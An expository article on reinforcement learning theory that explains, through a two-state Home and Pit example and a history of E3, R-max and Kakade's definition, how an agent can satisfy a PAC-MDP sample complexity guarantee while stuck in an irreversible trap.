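# Why PAC-MDP sample complexity guarantees can be met by an agent that has fallen into a trap

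## What are a Markov decision process, a PAC guarantee and a trap?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents which learn by acting. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then returns a number, called the reward, and moves to a new state. Nobody labels the actions as right or wrong, so the agent has to learn from the rewards which ones are good. Theorists have proved how quickly some algorithms do this, and one family of these theorems is called PAC-MDP. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard of success from the theory of classification. MDP stands for "Markov decision process", the usual mathematical model of an environment. With high probability, an algorithm with a PAC-MDP guarantee acts badly on only a limited number of steps in its whole run.

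Some environments contain traps, situations that an agent cannot escape and where it can earn little reward. PAC-MDP guarantees also cover these environments, and an agent can meet such a guarantee while stuck in a trap.

### States, rewards and value

Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, define a finite Markov decision process (MDP) by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution of rewards for each state and action, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. If an overheated engine makes a helicopter more likely to stall, the state has to include engine temperature.

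A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Under a stationary policy, the action depends only on the current state. A learning algorithm is also a policy, but the action depends on everything the agent has seen so far.

The value of a policy π from a state s is the reward that the agent can expect to collect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

V*(s) is the highest value any policy achieves from s. If rewards are between 0 and 1, V*(s) is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

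The quantity 1/(1−γ) is also called the "effective horizon" because it measures how far ahead the agent in effect looks. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is about 100 steps. Discounting is gradual, so a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its face value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, prove that with rewards of at most 1, the first (1/(1−γ)) · ln(1/(ε(1−γ))) steps contain all but ε of any policy's value. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is 1% of the maximum value, this is about 460 steps.

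Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe two interpretations of the discount factor γ. It can represent a preference for early rewards or the risk that something outside the agent's control ends the run. If each step has a 1% chance of ending the run this way, the expected total reward equals the discounted value at γ = 0.99, and the average run lasts 100 steps.

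### Learning without knowing the MDP

An agent that knew all the probabilities and rewards could compute an optimal policy before its first move. A PAC-MDP learner starts with little more than the numbers of states and actions and the discount factor. Suppose it has found an action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves it in the same state. Repeating that action forever has a discounted value of 50 at γ = 0.99. An untried action might give a reward of 1 every time, for a value of 100, or it might give nothing. The agent can find out only by trying it, which is called exploration. Kearns and Singh describe how an agent that explores too little may never come to act optimally, while one that explores too much collects little reward in the meantime.

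The requirement that a learner be probably approximately correct goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which addressed the easier problem of learning to recognize things from examples. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, describes a small child looking at a book of animals while an adult says whether each picture shows a dog. The pictures are drawn independently from one fixed but arbitrary distribution. After some number of examples, the learner commits to a rule. The rule is approximately correct if it mislabels a new picture from the same distribution with probability at most ε, and the learner must find such a rule with probability at least 1−δ. The definition allows for ε because very rare pictures may not appear in a sample of reasonable size, and for δ because the whole sample may, by bad luck,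 be very unrepresentative.

Valiant illustrates the reasoning with an urn. Suppose it holds a vast number of marbles of ten types, in unknown proportions, and we want a sample in which the missing types together make up less than 1% of the urn. For S types, Valiant's bound is 2h(S + ln h) draws, where 1/h is both the share of the urn that the sample may miss and the permitted chance of failure. With h = 100 and S = 10, that is about 2,900 draws, whatever the proportions.

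The argument works because drawing from the urn gives the sampler information about it without changing it. Similarly, a child who calls a fox a dog turns the page and sees the same next picture as a child who answered correctly. In an MDP, the agent's action affects which state comes next, so a mistake changes the data the agent sees afterwards and may permanently cut it off from some of the data. There is therefore no fixed distribution for drawing training examples or testing the result. An error rate of ε also loses most of its meaning, because one wrong action in a state the agent visits once can determine everything that follows.

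In online learning, a learner has to perform well while it is still learning. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that catastrophe is impossible in the standard version, because the learner and the optimal policy face the same states and no single reward can be arbitrarily large or small. Strehl and colleagues note that Valiant's learner makes all its mistakes in a training phase and then outputs a finished rule, whereas an agent in an MDP acts for real from the first step. A PAC-MDP guarantee therefore limits the number of bad steps in the whole run, but not when they happen or how bad they are.

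### Traps

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and cannot recover on its own after a crash. An MDP represents the wreck as an absorbing state, where every action leads back to the same state. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) reduces the situation to two states. In state 1, action a gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent there, while action b sends it to state 2, where it receives a reward of 0 forever, whatever it does. At γ = 0.99, V* is 100 in state 1 and 0 in state 2.

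A trap is a set of states that the agent cannot leave and from which the best achievable value is much lower than it was before entry. The definition includes value because many absorbing states are good for the agent. In a two-state example from Kearns and Singh, the absorbing state gives a large reward at every step, so the goal is to get stuck there. A trap can also contain many states that the agent can move between. Moldovan and Abbeel mention skiers who avoid going down into a valley that has no lift. A skier in that valley can still move around but cannot get back up. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) similarly defines an irreversible outcome as a set of states that the agent cannot leave and that does not contain its goal.

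How much a trap reduces the value of a policy depends on the discount factor γ, and an optimal policy may risk falling into one. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, less one point for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd where, on 1% of trips, somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. A robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually. If the robot receives its 90 or 80 points on delivery and sets off again at once, then at γ = 0.99 the direct route is worth about 770 points and the safe one about 360, so the optimal policy is to go through the crowd. At γ = 0.9999 the figures are roughly 8,100 and 40,000, so the safe route is optimal. Kosoy removes this dependence by letting γ approach 1, and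 defines the actions that avoid traps as those that lose no value in that limit.

### Communicating, unichain, multichain and "ergodic"

Whether an MDP contains a trap depends on which states lead to which. Under a fixed policy, the agent's path is a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left to make. A finite chain eventually enters a recurrent class, a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. All other states are transient, meaning that the chain may visit them for a while but eventually stops returning.

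An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy can take the agent from one to the other. It is unichain if every policy produces a chain with a single recurrent class, so the agent's long-run behavior under a given policy doesn't depend on where it starts. It is multichain if at least one policy produces two or more recurrent classes, so the starting state or an early chance transition can determine where the agent spends the rest of its time. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that some authors also use "multichain" for any MDP.

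It is tempting to equate "multichain" with "has traps", but the properties cross:

| Environment | Communicating? | Unichain or multichain? | Trap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms with an open door; the agent may stay or walk through | Yes | Multichain | No |
| A helicopter that can hover forever or crash | No | Multichain | Yes |
| A worn-out helicopter that crashes eventually, however well it flies | No | Unichain | Yes |

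The two rooms are multichain because each room is its own recurrent class under the policy "stay where you are". Neither room is a trap, since the agent can change its policy and leave. The worn-out helicopter does have a trap, even though every policy ends in the wreck and so has only one recurrent class. Suppose the helicopter earns 1 per step in the air and, even with the best handling, has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step. At γ = 0.99, the best achievable value drops from about 91 to 0 when it crashes. Of the three properties, only "communicating" rules out traps.

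The word "ergodic" is used in two senses. Kearns and Singh call a policy ergodic if its chain has a well-defined stationary distribution, meaning that the proportion of time spent in each state settles in the long run. They call an MDP unichain if every policy in it is ergodic. Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy, a property others call communicating. They describe this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The two rooms are therefore ergodic only in Moldovan and Abbeel's sense, and the worn-out helicopter only in Kearns and Singh's.

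Some papers use a stricter version of the "every policy" sense. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reserves "ergodic" for MDPs in which all the states form one recurrent class under every stationary deterministic policy, and *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) also requires the chain to be aperiodic, meaning that it does not return to its states in a fixed cycle. All of these definitions differ from that of communicating MDPs in requiring something of "every" policy rather than "some" policy, as *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) points out. The distinction matters in practice. According to Moldovan and Abbeel, almost all proposed exploration methods assume that any state is reachable from any other, and most physical systems violate this assumption because they would break before any reasonable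 amount of exploration.

### Three algorithms and a puzzle

E3, R-max and Delayed Q-learning dominate the PAC-MDP literature. The bibliography *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* dates the conference papers that introduced E3 and R-max to 1998 and 2001. Kearns and Singh's E3, short for Explicit Explore or Exploit, builds a model of the states it has visited often and uses it to plan how to either collect near-optimal reward or reach a state it has not yet visited often enough to model. R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz describe in *R-MAX* (2002), starts from a model in which every action gives the maximum reward. It acts optimally for that model while correcting it from experience. *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* by Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006) introduced Delayed Q-learning, which uses no model and stores only a value estimate for each state-action pair.

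PAC-MDP guarantees hold in every finite MDP, including those with traps, and Kearns and Singh state that their discounted result extends to arbitrary multichain MDPs "without any modification". But a learner that starts without knowing the MDP may fall into a trap and stay there for the rest of an endless run, earning almost no reward. This seems to conflict with the guarantee, which limits the number of steps on which the learner acts badly.

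## How can an agent ruin its prospects and still make few errors?

A PAC-MDP guarantee compares the agent with the best that any policy could do from the agent's current state. Inside a trap, even the best policy earns little, so an agent that earns almost nothing there may be acting optimally. If it is, its steps in the trap don't count as errors, however many it takes.

### The definition

The definition comes from Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, and Strehl and colleagues restate it for discounted MDPs. Run an algorithm in an MDP. Let sₜ be the state at timestep t, and let 𝒜ₜ be the algorithm's policy at that time. For a fixed ε > 0, the sample complexity of exploration is the number of timesteps t at which

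V^𝒜ₜ(sₜ) < V*(sₜ) − ε

An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, for every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1, this number is below some polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ) with probability at least 1−δ, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Strehl and colleagues call an algorithm "efficient PAC-MDP" only if its memory and computation per step also stay below a polynomial.

The left side of the inequality is the value of the learning algorithm. Its actions depend on the whole history, so 𝒜ₜ covers everything the agent will do from now on, including what it will do differently after learning more. If the agent is about to try a poor action twice and then drop it, V^𝒜ₜ(sₜ) includes both the reward lost on the two tries and the benefit of what the agent learns from them. Kakade calls the criterion "somewhat self-referential", since the algorithm's performance is judged along the path it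 produces.

The right side is the highest value that any policy achieves from the same state sₜ. Neither side refers to where the agent started or to rewards it has already missed. In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) count errors the same way in environments that need not be MDPs, where the next observation may depend on the full history hₜ. They replace sₜ with hₜ on both sides. Any past mistake is then part of hₜ, and V*(hₜ) is the best value achievable after it.

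The count goes up by one whenever the shortfall exceeds ε, whether by a little or a lot.

### Home and Pit

Consider an MDP with two states, Home and Pit. At Home, action a gives a reward of 0.8 and keeps the agent there, while action b gives 0 and takes it to Pit. Pit is absorbing, and both actions give 0 there. Let γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. The optimal policy at Home always plays a, so V*(Home) = 0.8/(1−0.99) = 80. V*(Pit) is 0.

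Suppose an agent that knows none of this plays b first. It will never receive any reward, so its value at Home is 0 and its shortfall is 80, which counts as an error. The agent is then in Pit, where its value and the best achievable value are both 0, so its shortfall is 0 at every later step, whatever it does. It makes only one error in an endless run. Kakade suggests labeling near-optimal steps "exploitation" and the others "exploration", so this agent would count as exploring on its first step and exploiting on every later one.

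A PAC-MDP bound must hold in every finite MDP, including one where b leads somewhere good, so a low error count in one MDP is not enough. But an algorithm that always falls into Pit on its first move can still be PAC-MDP. One example is R-max with only its first action changed, so that it always starts with b. R-max's guarantee holds from any starting state, so it holds from wherever b leaves the agent. The modified algorithm therefore makes at most one more error than R-max's bound allows, which is still polynomial. Similarly, an agent could begin with a thousand random actions and add at most a thousand errors.

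Two agents can receive the same rewards and make different numbers of errors. Suppose Home has a third action, "wait", which gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent at Home. An agent that waits forever receives 0 at every step, just like the agent in Pit. But action a remains available to it, so V* stays at 80 and every step is an error. Its error count eventually exceeds any finite bound, while the fallen agent makes one error.

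The error count doesn't measure how much value an agent loses. An agent that waits for two steps and then plays a forever has a shortfall of about 1.6 on the first step and 0.8 on the second. Only the first exceeds ε, so this agent makes exactly one error, as does the agent that played b, even though it loses about 1.6 of its 80 points of value and the agent that played b loses all 80.

An agent can even fall into Pit without making any errors. Suppose Home has a risky action that gives a reward of 0.8, the same as action a, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dropping the agent into Pit each time it is played. Always playing it has a value of 0.8/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9999), or about 79.2. That is within 1 of the optimum, so no step at Home counts as an error, and neither does any step in Pit. Yet the agent will almost surely fall, after 10,000 steps on average. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the value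 would be about 72.8, and every step at Home would count as an error until the agent fell.

### Errors before the fall

Since 𝒜ₜ includes the agent's future behavior, errors can begin before the agent does anything wrong. Suppose the agent will play a for 1,000 steps and then b, and nothing it observes on the way will change this. When the fall is n steps away, the agent will still collect 0.8 on each of those n steps and nothing afterwards. Its shortfall is

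80 × 0.99ⁿ

This exceeds 1 for every n from 0 to 436. The agent therefore makes 437 errors, the last of which is the fall itself. On the other 436 steps, it plays the optimal action a. The first 564 steps of the run are near-optimal, because the fall is still so far away that losing everything at Home reduces the discounted value by less than 1.

If the agent plays action *a* for a million steps before playing *b*, it still makes 437 errors, all at the end. So a long record of near-optimal behavior is not evidence that an agent has already made its errors.

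The number of errors from a planned fall grows only with the logarithm of the value lost, because each further step of delay reduces the shortfall by 1%. With rewards of at most 1, the worst possible fall, from a value of 100 to 0, would produce 459 errors. A fall that lowered the value by only 2 would produce 69.

*PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012) proves that some MDPs are hard for every algorithm. In its construction, the agent first spends about 1/(1−γ) steps in a state where its action makes no difference. It then reaches a state where one action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a long spell of high reward instead of a long spell of none. If the agent is going to choose wrongly in the second state, its steps in the first can also count as errors, which multiplies the number of unavoidable errors by roughly 1/(1−γ).

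Szita and Szepesvári (2010), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds*, mention the option of instead counting the steps on which Q*(sₜ, aₜ) < V*(sₜ) − ε, where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each action is then assessed separately, so the fall into Pit is a single error, even if the agent's policy had been leading there for many steps. But this count misses losses that build up slowly. Waiting once at Home and then acting optimally reduces value by only 0.8, which is less than ε, so an agent that waits forever would make no errors by this count, but would keep making errors forever under Kakade's definition.

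### Learning inside the trap

A PAC-MDP guarantee still constrains how an agent acts in a trap. If one action in Pit instead gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 0.02, V*(Pit) becomes 2 and V*(Home) remains 80.

Suppose the agent plays b first, then the worse action in Pit for 100 steps, and then the better one forever. With k steps of the worse action left, its value is 2 × 0.99ᵏ, which is 2 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ) below the best possible. This shortfall exceeds 1 only when k is at least 69, so the agent makes 32 errors in Pit, in addition to the one at Home. The other 68 steps of the worse action are not errors, because the agent will switch soon enough that its value is within 1 of the best possible.

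From then on the agent receives 0.02 per step, a fortieth of what it could have received at Home, and makes no more errors. If it never learned to prefer the better action, its shortfall would stay at 2 and every step would be an error. So a PAC-MDP algorithm has to learn to act well inside the trap, at least where its shortfall would otherwise exceed ε. If the better action gave a reward of only 0.01, V*(Pit) would be 1, and the agent could ignore that action forever without making an error.

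### How many errors do the published bounds allow?

The agents above that fall into Pit make between 0 and about 1,000 errors on average. The proven bounds are far higher. Strehl and colleagues give one for R-max and one for Delayed Q-learning. Szita and Szepesvári improve on the R-max bound with Mormax, a version of R-max that keeps collecting new data about actions it has already modeled.

Researchers still use the definition. For example, *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) presents an algorithm that gives more weight to exploration where it is more uncertain about the MDP. Ma and Lee measure it by the number of steps on which the shortfall from V*(sₜ) exceeds ε in one endless run without resets. Their theorem covers any finite MDP, including those with traps.

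The table gives each bound without its constants and logarithms, and its value for two states, two actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.

| Algorithm | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| R-max | S²A / (ε³(1−γ)⁶) | 8 × 10¹² |
| Delayed Q-learning | SA / (ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Mormax | SA / (ε²(1−γ)⁶) | 4 × 10¹² |
| EUBRL | SA / (ε²(1−γ)³) + S²A / (ε(1−γ)²) | 4 × 10⁶ |

These values are only rough, since the omitted constants can be large. At a million steps per second, an agent would need about three months to take as many steps as the figure for R-max, and nearly 1,300 years for Delayed Q-learning. The figure for Delayed Q-learning is larger mainly because its bound has two extra factors of the horizon, 1/(1−γ), each equal to 100. Its better dependence on the number of states matters much less here because there are only two states.

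Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that such worst-case bounds can be too conservative for MDPs met in practice. There is also a limit to how much the bounds can be tightened, because Lattimore and Hutter prove that for any algorithm, there is an MDP in which the number of errors is, with probability at least δ, on the order of SA/(ε²(1−γ)³), times a logarithm of 1/δ. The leading term for EUBRL matches this. Although an agent in Pit can fall only once, even the best possible bound therefore allows enough errors for thousands of falls like the one that takes 437 errors.

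Ma and Lee change one detail of Kakade's count by evaluating the policy πₜ that the agent has computed from its current beliefs, leaving out what it will learn later. This can raise or lower the number of errors. Suppose an agent's computed policy is "always a" for 1,000 steps, and it then wrongly revises the policy to play b. It makes one error by this count and 437 by Kakade's. In the Pit with two actions, an agent whose computed policy for 100 steps is to play the worse action makes 100 errors instead of 32. Both versions compare the agent with V* at its current state, so an agent that acts optimally in Pit makes no further errors.

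### Does the agent lose little reward?

An agent can make few errors and still lose a lot of reward. In the original example, the agent that plays b first makes only one error but misses 0.8 reward at every step, or 800,000 over its first million steps. Kakade distinguishes the sample complexity of exploration from the problem of maximizing total reward over a run. A bound on errors leads to a statement about the reward collected only if the run is long enough and additional ergodicity assumptions hold. The Home and Pit example violates those assumptions.

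Even without traps, the lost reward can grow forever. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, study learning in episodes of fixed length, each starting from a state drawn from the same distribution. They count an episode as a mistake if the expected reward of the agent's policy is more than ε below the optimum. An agent can therefore fall more than ε/2 short in every episode and still satisfy the bound. According to Dann and colleagues, many PAC algorithms do behave this way, because they stop learning once they have found a good enough policy.

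In that setting, the agent loses at most ε per episode after its last mistake. An agent in a trap has no such limit on its loss. Its shortfall in Pit is 0 measured against V*(Pit), but 80 measured against what it could have had at Home. Reducing ε does not change this. With ε = 0.001, the agent that plays b first still makes exactly one error.

### Does the agent find a good policy?

A PAC-MDP algorithm need not end up with a good policy for the whole MDP, or even for the starting state. Some readers also assume that it must, perhaps because "PAC" has a second meaning in reinforcement learning. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the goal of PAC reinforcement learning as outputting, with probability at least 1−δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best in some class. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) uses a similar definition. It credits Strehl,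 Li and Littman with adapting the PAC framework to sequential decisions, but their definition does not require the algorithm to output a policy.

The two standards give different results for Home and Pit. Steier measures the value of the final policy from the distribution of starting states. If the agent starts at Home, a policy that plays b there is 80 points short and fails. Under Kakade's definition, an agent that plays b and stays in Pit makes only one error and passes. Steier's learner also practices in episodes, so after falling into Pit it can start the next episode at Home and try something else. Kosoy observes that most approaches with performance guarantees either allow many fatal mistakes in training or assume that no mistake is fatal.

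*Improving Reinforcement Learning Sample-Efficiency using Local Approximation* (2025) goes further and defines a PAC-MDP algorithm as one that, after a polynomial number of steps, has probably learned the optimal value of every state to within ε. The agent that plays b first cannot do this, because it has never tried a and cannot learn a's reward from inside Pit. In some MDPs, no algorithm could meet this definition. If Home had exits to two separate pits with unknown rewards, an agent could enter only one and would never learn the value of the other. R-max is still PAC-MDP in Kakade's sense in that MDP, because once it is inside one pit, the value of the other has no effect on its errors.

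Kakade says that the guarantee covers only the states that the agent "happens to visit", and does not provide a near-optimal policy from every state. Strehl and colleagues explain that the original discounted guarantee for E3 does require the agent to halt after a polynomial amount of time and output a policy, but that policy only has to be near-optimal from the agent's current state. If the agent halts in Pit, any policy meets this requirement.

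## Why is performance measured from the agent's current state?

The first PAC guarantee for reinforcement learning measured performance from a fixed starting state, so an agent could not meet it by acting well inside a trap. Later researchers changed the standard in several steps because they wanted guarantees for agents that cannot return to the start. They originally chose to measure from the current state for a reason related to discounting, not traps.

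### Fiechter's reset

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Fiechter, 1994) adapts Valiant's framework by giving the learner a reset, which interrupts the current run and returns the learner to a fixed initial state. The learner practices in a series of runs from that state and then outputs a policy. With probability at least 1−δ, the policy's value from the initial state must be within ε of the optimum. Fiechter's algorithm achieves this in any finite MDP, in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1−γ) and the largest reward.

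The reset makes a trap harmless in practice runs, because after a fall into Pit the next run starts at Home. The reset also makes it reasonable to fail a learner whose final policy leads into a trap.

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain the motive with an extreme case. The agent's first action takes it into one of two regions with no path between them, one with generally large rewards and the other with generally small ones. The agent has no information about which action leads where, so its choice is arbitrary. They write that Fiechter's assumption of a reset avoids "unfairly penalizing" a learner that chooses wrongly. With a reset, the learner can visit both regions before it has to output a policy, so the choice is no longer arbitrary by then.

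The drawback of relying on a reset is that few agents have one. Resetting a robot helicopter after a crash, for example, would mean supplying another helicopter. Strehl and Littman observe that the most natural form of the reinforcement learning problem has no reset, and that adding one makes the problem easier. With a reset, a learner can find an arbitrarily good policy after a number of experiences that does not depend on the number of states, which is impossible in general without one.

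### E3 and "youthful mistakes"

Kearns and Singh wanted a guarantee for an agent that learns in one unbroken run without resets. Earlier results for general MDPs described only what happens in the limit. For example, Watkins's Q-learning converges to the optimal values if the agent visits every state infinitely often, but that result does not bound how long convergence takes. In Home and Pit, no agent can satisfy the condition, because it cannot keep visiting both states.

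Their algorithm, E3, works as follows:

1. In a state that it does not yet know well, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. Kearns and Singh call this "balanced wandering".
2. Once the agent has visited a state often enough for its estimates to be reliable, the state becomes known.
3. The agent keeps a model of the known states only. In this model, every transition out of the known states leads to a single absorbing state with no reward, which stands for everything the agent has yet to learn.
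4. On reaching a known state, the agent computes two plans from the model. One collects as much reward as possible while staying among the known states. The other has the highest possible chance of leaving them within the horizon.
5. If the first plan is good enough compared with V* at the current state, the agent halts and outputs it. Otherwise it follows the second plan and returns to balanced wandering when it reaches an unknown state.

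Step 5 requires the agent to know V*, which Kearns and Singh assume at first to simplify the presentation. They remove this assumption by having the agent consider the exploration plan first. The agent explores as long as it has a large enough chance of reaching an unknown state, and otherwise halts. In this version, the agent explores every state it can reach in a reasonable time before it exploits anything.

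In Home and Pit, E3 falls into Pit within two steps. It starts with an arbitrary action at Home. If that action is a, the agent stays at Home and next takes b, the action it has tried least, which leads to Pit. In Pit, it alternates between the two actions until Pit becomes known. No plan can then reach an unknown state, so it halts and outputs a policy for Pit.

An agent that has fallen into a trap can still satisfy the discounted half of Kearns and Singh's main theorem. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ, the agent halts in some state i after a number of actions polynomial in the number of states, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1−γ) and the largest reward, and outputs a policy whose value from i is at least V*(i) − ε. It does not restrict which state i is.

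Kearns and Singh do not ask for near-optimal return from the start because, when later rewards count for less, an agent can never make up for its "youthful mistakes". This is true even in an MDP without traps. Suppose Home is the only state, its actions are a and "wait", and an agent waits for its first 100 steps and then plays a forever. Its discounted return from the start is 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 80, or about 29, which is 51 short of the optimum, and no later behavior could reduce this gap. Yet over its first million steps, the agent averages a reward of 0.79992 per step, against a possible 0.8.

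They conclude that in the discounted case, the most one can ask is that after polynomial time the agent has a near-optimal policy from its current state. If the clock were reset to zero and that state became the start state, this policy would do nearly as well as the best policy.

Measuring performance from the current state is harmless for the agent that waited. It has lost some time, but it can still get everything it could have had at Home. An agent in Pit has lost all of that, and measuring from its current state ignores this loss too. Kearns and Singh's argument concerns only lost time, but the criterion they adopt ignores both losses.

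Strehl and Littman (2005), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*, connect this criterion to Fiechter's. In any sufficiently long run, the agent must visit some state repeatedly, and this state can serve as a "post hoc" starting state. By returning to it, the agent can gather the data that Fiechter's learner would gather by resetting. But the agent's path determines which state this is, and in Home and Pit it is Pit.

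Performance could instead be measured by averaging the agent's discounted return over all the states it visits, an option Strehl and Littman consider in their 2008 paper. But the discount factor then has no effect on which behavior is best. A reward counts in full in the return from the step where it is received, γ times as much in the return from the step before, and so on, so over a long run nearly every reward receives the same total weight of about 1/(1−γ). Maximizing this average is therefore the same as maximizing the average reward per step.

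### Average reward and the worst starting state

The other half of Kearns and Singh's theorem measures average reward per step, with no discounting. Early losses matter less as the run gets longer, so the agent doesn't need to halt, and the theorem concerns the reward it actually collects from its first step onward.

Average reward over a finite run reflects the quality of a policy only if the run is long enough. Kearns and Singh illustrate this with an agent that starts in a state without reward and has a small chance at each step of moving to a state with a large reward, where it stays. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, even an optimal agent will probably have received no reward after 100 steps. They define the ε-return mixing time of a policy as the number of steps after which its average reward stays within ε of its long-run average, whatever the starting state. The benchmark for E3 is the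 best policy whose mixing time is at most T. After a number of steps polynomial in T, the number of states, 1/ε, 1/δ and the largest reward, E3's average reward is, with probability at least 1−δ, no more than ε below that policy's long-run average.

A standard that includes every reward since the first step can still fail to reflect a fall into a trap. The theorem assumes that the MDP is unichain, which excludes Home and Pit, because under the policy "always a" each of its two states is a recurrent class of its own. The assumption doesn't help with traps in unichain MDPs either. Every policy has a recurrent class inside the trap, and since that is its only recurrent class, the agent ends up there whatever policy it follows. The worn-out helicopter crashes sooner or later however well it flies, so its long-run average is 0 under every policy, and this measure does not penalize crashing it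 on the first day.

In a multichain MDP, a policy's long-run average can depend on where the agent starts, so Kearns and Singh need to say which start the benchmark uses. They offer two options. One is the criterion from the discounted case, under which the agent only needs a near-optimal policy from its current state. The other is to judge each policy by its worst starting state. If U^π(i) is the long-run average reward of policy π from state i, the agent competes with

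max_π min_i U^π(i)

where the maximum is over policies that mix within time T.

In Home and Pit, this benchmark is 0 because every policy averages 0 from Pit, including "always a", which averages 0.8 from Home. The trapped agent also averages 0, so it meets the benchmark. So does an agent that waits at Home forever, although that agent makes an error at every step under Kakade's definition. The worst-start benchmark is therefore a weaker standard than Kakade's, since a single pit anywhere in the MDP lowers it for every agent, including those that never reach the pit.

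In the original R-max paper, Brafman and Tennenholtz use a worst-start benchmark, which values each policy from its worst starting state. Their setting is a stochastic game, in which rewards and transitions also depend on an adversary's actions. An MDP is the special case in which the adversary has only one action. They assume that the agent recognizes its current state, observes its payoffs and the adversary's actions, and knows the largest possible reward. They prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, R-max attains an expected average reward no more than 2ε below the best worst-start value among policies that mix within time T. This takes a number of steps polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. An agent that does not know T can run the algorithm for T = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

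Early losses have less effect on the agent's average reward the longer it runs. Brafman and Tennenholtz divide the run into phases of T steps. If learning takes L phases and rewards are at most 1, they have the agent act for about L/ε more phases to compensate. With ε = 0.01, 1,000 phases of learning require about 100,000 phases of near-optimal behavior. This works in Home and Pit only because "near-optimal" means an average near 0 for an agent that has fallen. Running longer would not bring that agent's average closer to 0.8.

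Their paper does not bound the number of errors or give a guarantee for discounted rewards. About discounting, they say only that an agent cannot make up its initial losses, and that Kearns and Singh's approach would carry over to R-max with similar guarantees.

Brafman and Tennenholtz ask whether their benchmark makes the task too easy, since it doesn't require the agent to achieve the value of the initial state, or even of the best one. They answer with an example that closely resembles Home and Pit. The optimal action in state s is a, and any other action leads to a state with a very low value. An agent without prior knowledge cannot know that it should play a. It can conclude that a is good only after trying the other actions and comparing the results, which requires many visits to s. So the agent can learn to act well only in states that it can keep returning to.

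They call taking the minimum "the only reasonable choice", but the example shows only that one cannot require the value of the initial state. It gives no reason to prefer the worst state to the current one, and the current-state criterion is stricter for an agent that has not yet fallen into a trap. They do say their results are "primarily interesting" for irreducible games, in which every state remains reachable from every other whatever stationary strategies the players follow. In those games, the best long-run average is the same from every starting state, so taking the minimum changes nothing.

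Brafman and Tennenholtz also equate irreducibility with the ergodicity assumption behind E3, but the assumption in Kearns and Singh's journal paper is weaker because it allows transient states.

### From one halting state to every visited state

Kakade found the difference between the two halves of the E3 theorem "somewhat artificial", because one could make the undiscounted version halt and the discounted version doesn't really need to. The theorem's mixing times also seem irrelevant to what the algorithm does. Kakade therefore dropped both the distinction and the mixing times, and asked only whether, from each state it visits, the agent acts near-optimally over the chosen horizon.

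Kakade changed the E3 guarantee in two ways. E3's discounted guarantee concerns the policy that the agent outputs when it halts, while Kakade evaluates the algorithm's own future behavior. E3 also has to find only one state from which it has a good policy, whereas an agent that meets Kakade's standard is near-optimal from every state it visits, apart from a polynomial number of exceptions that does not grow with the length of the run. Kakade proves that a modified R-max meets this standard. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* credits Kakade's thesis with removing the mixing-time assumption.

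Kakade also proves a version without discounting, which divides the run into cycles of T steps. At each step, it compares the reward the agent can expect by the end of the current cycle with the most any policy could collect by then from the same state. An agent that will fall into Pit partway through a cycle can make errors from the start of that cycle, but not in earlier cycles. Once the agent is in Pit, both amounts are 0, as they are with discounting.

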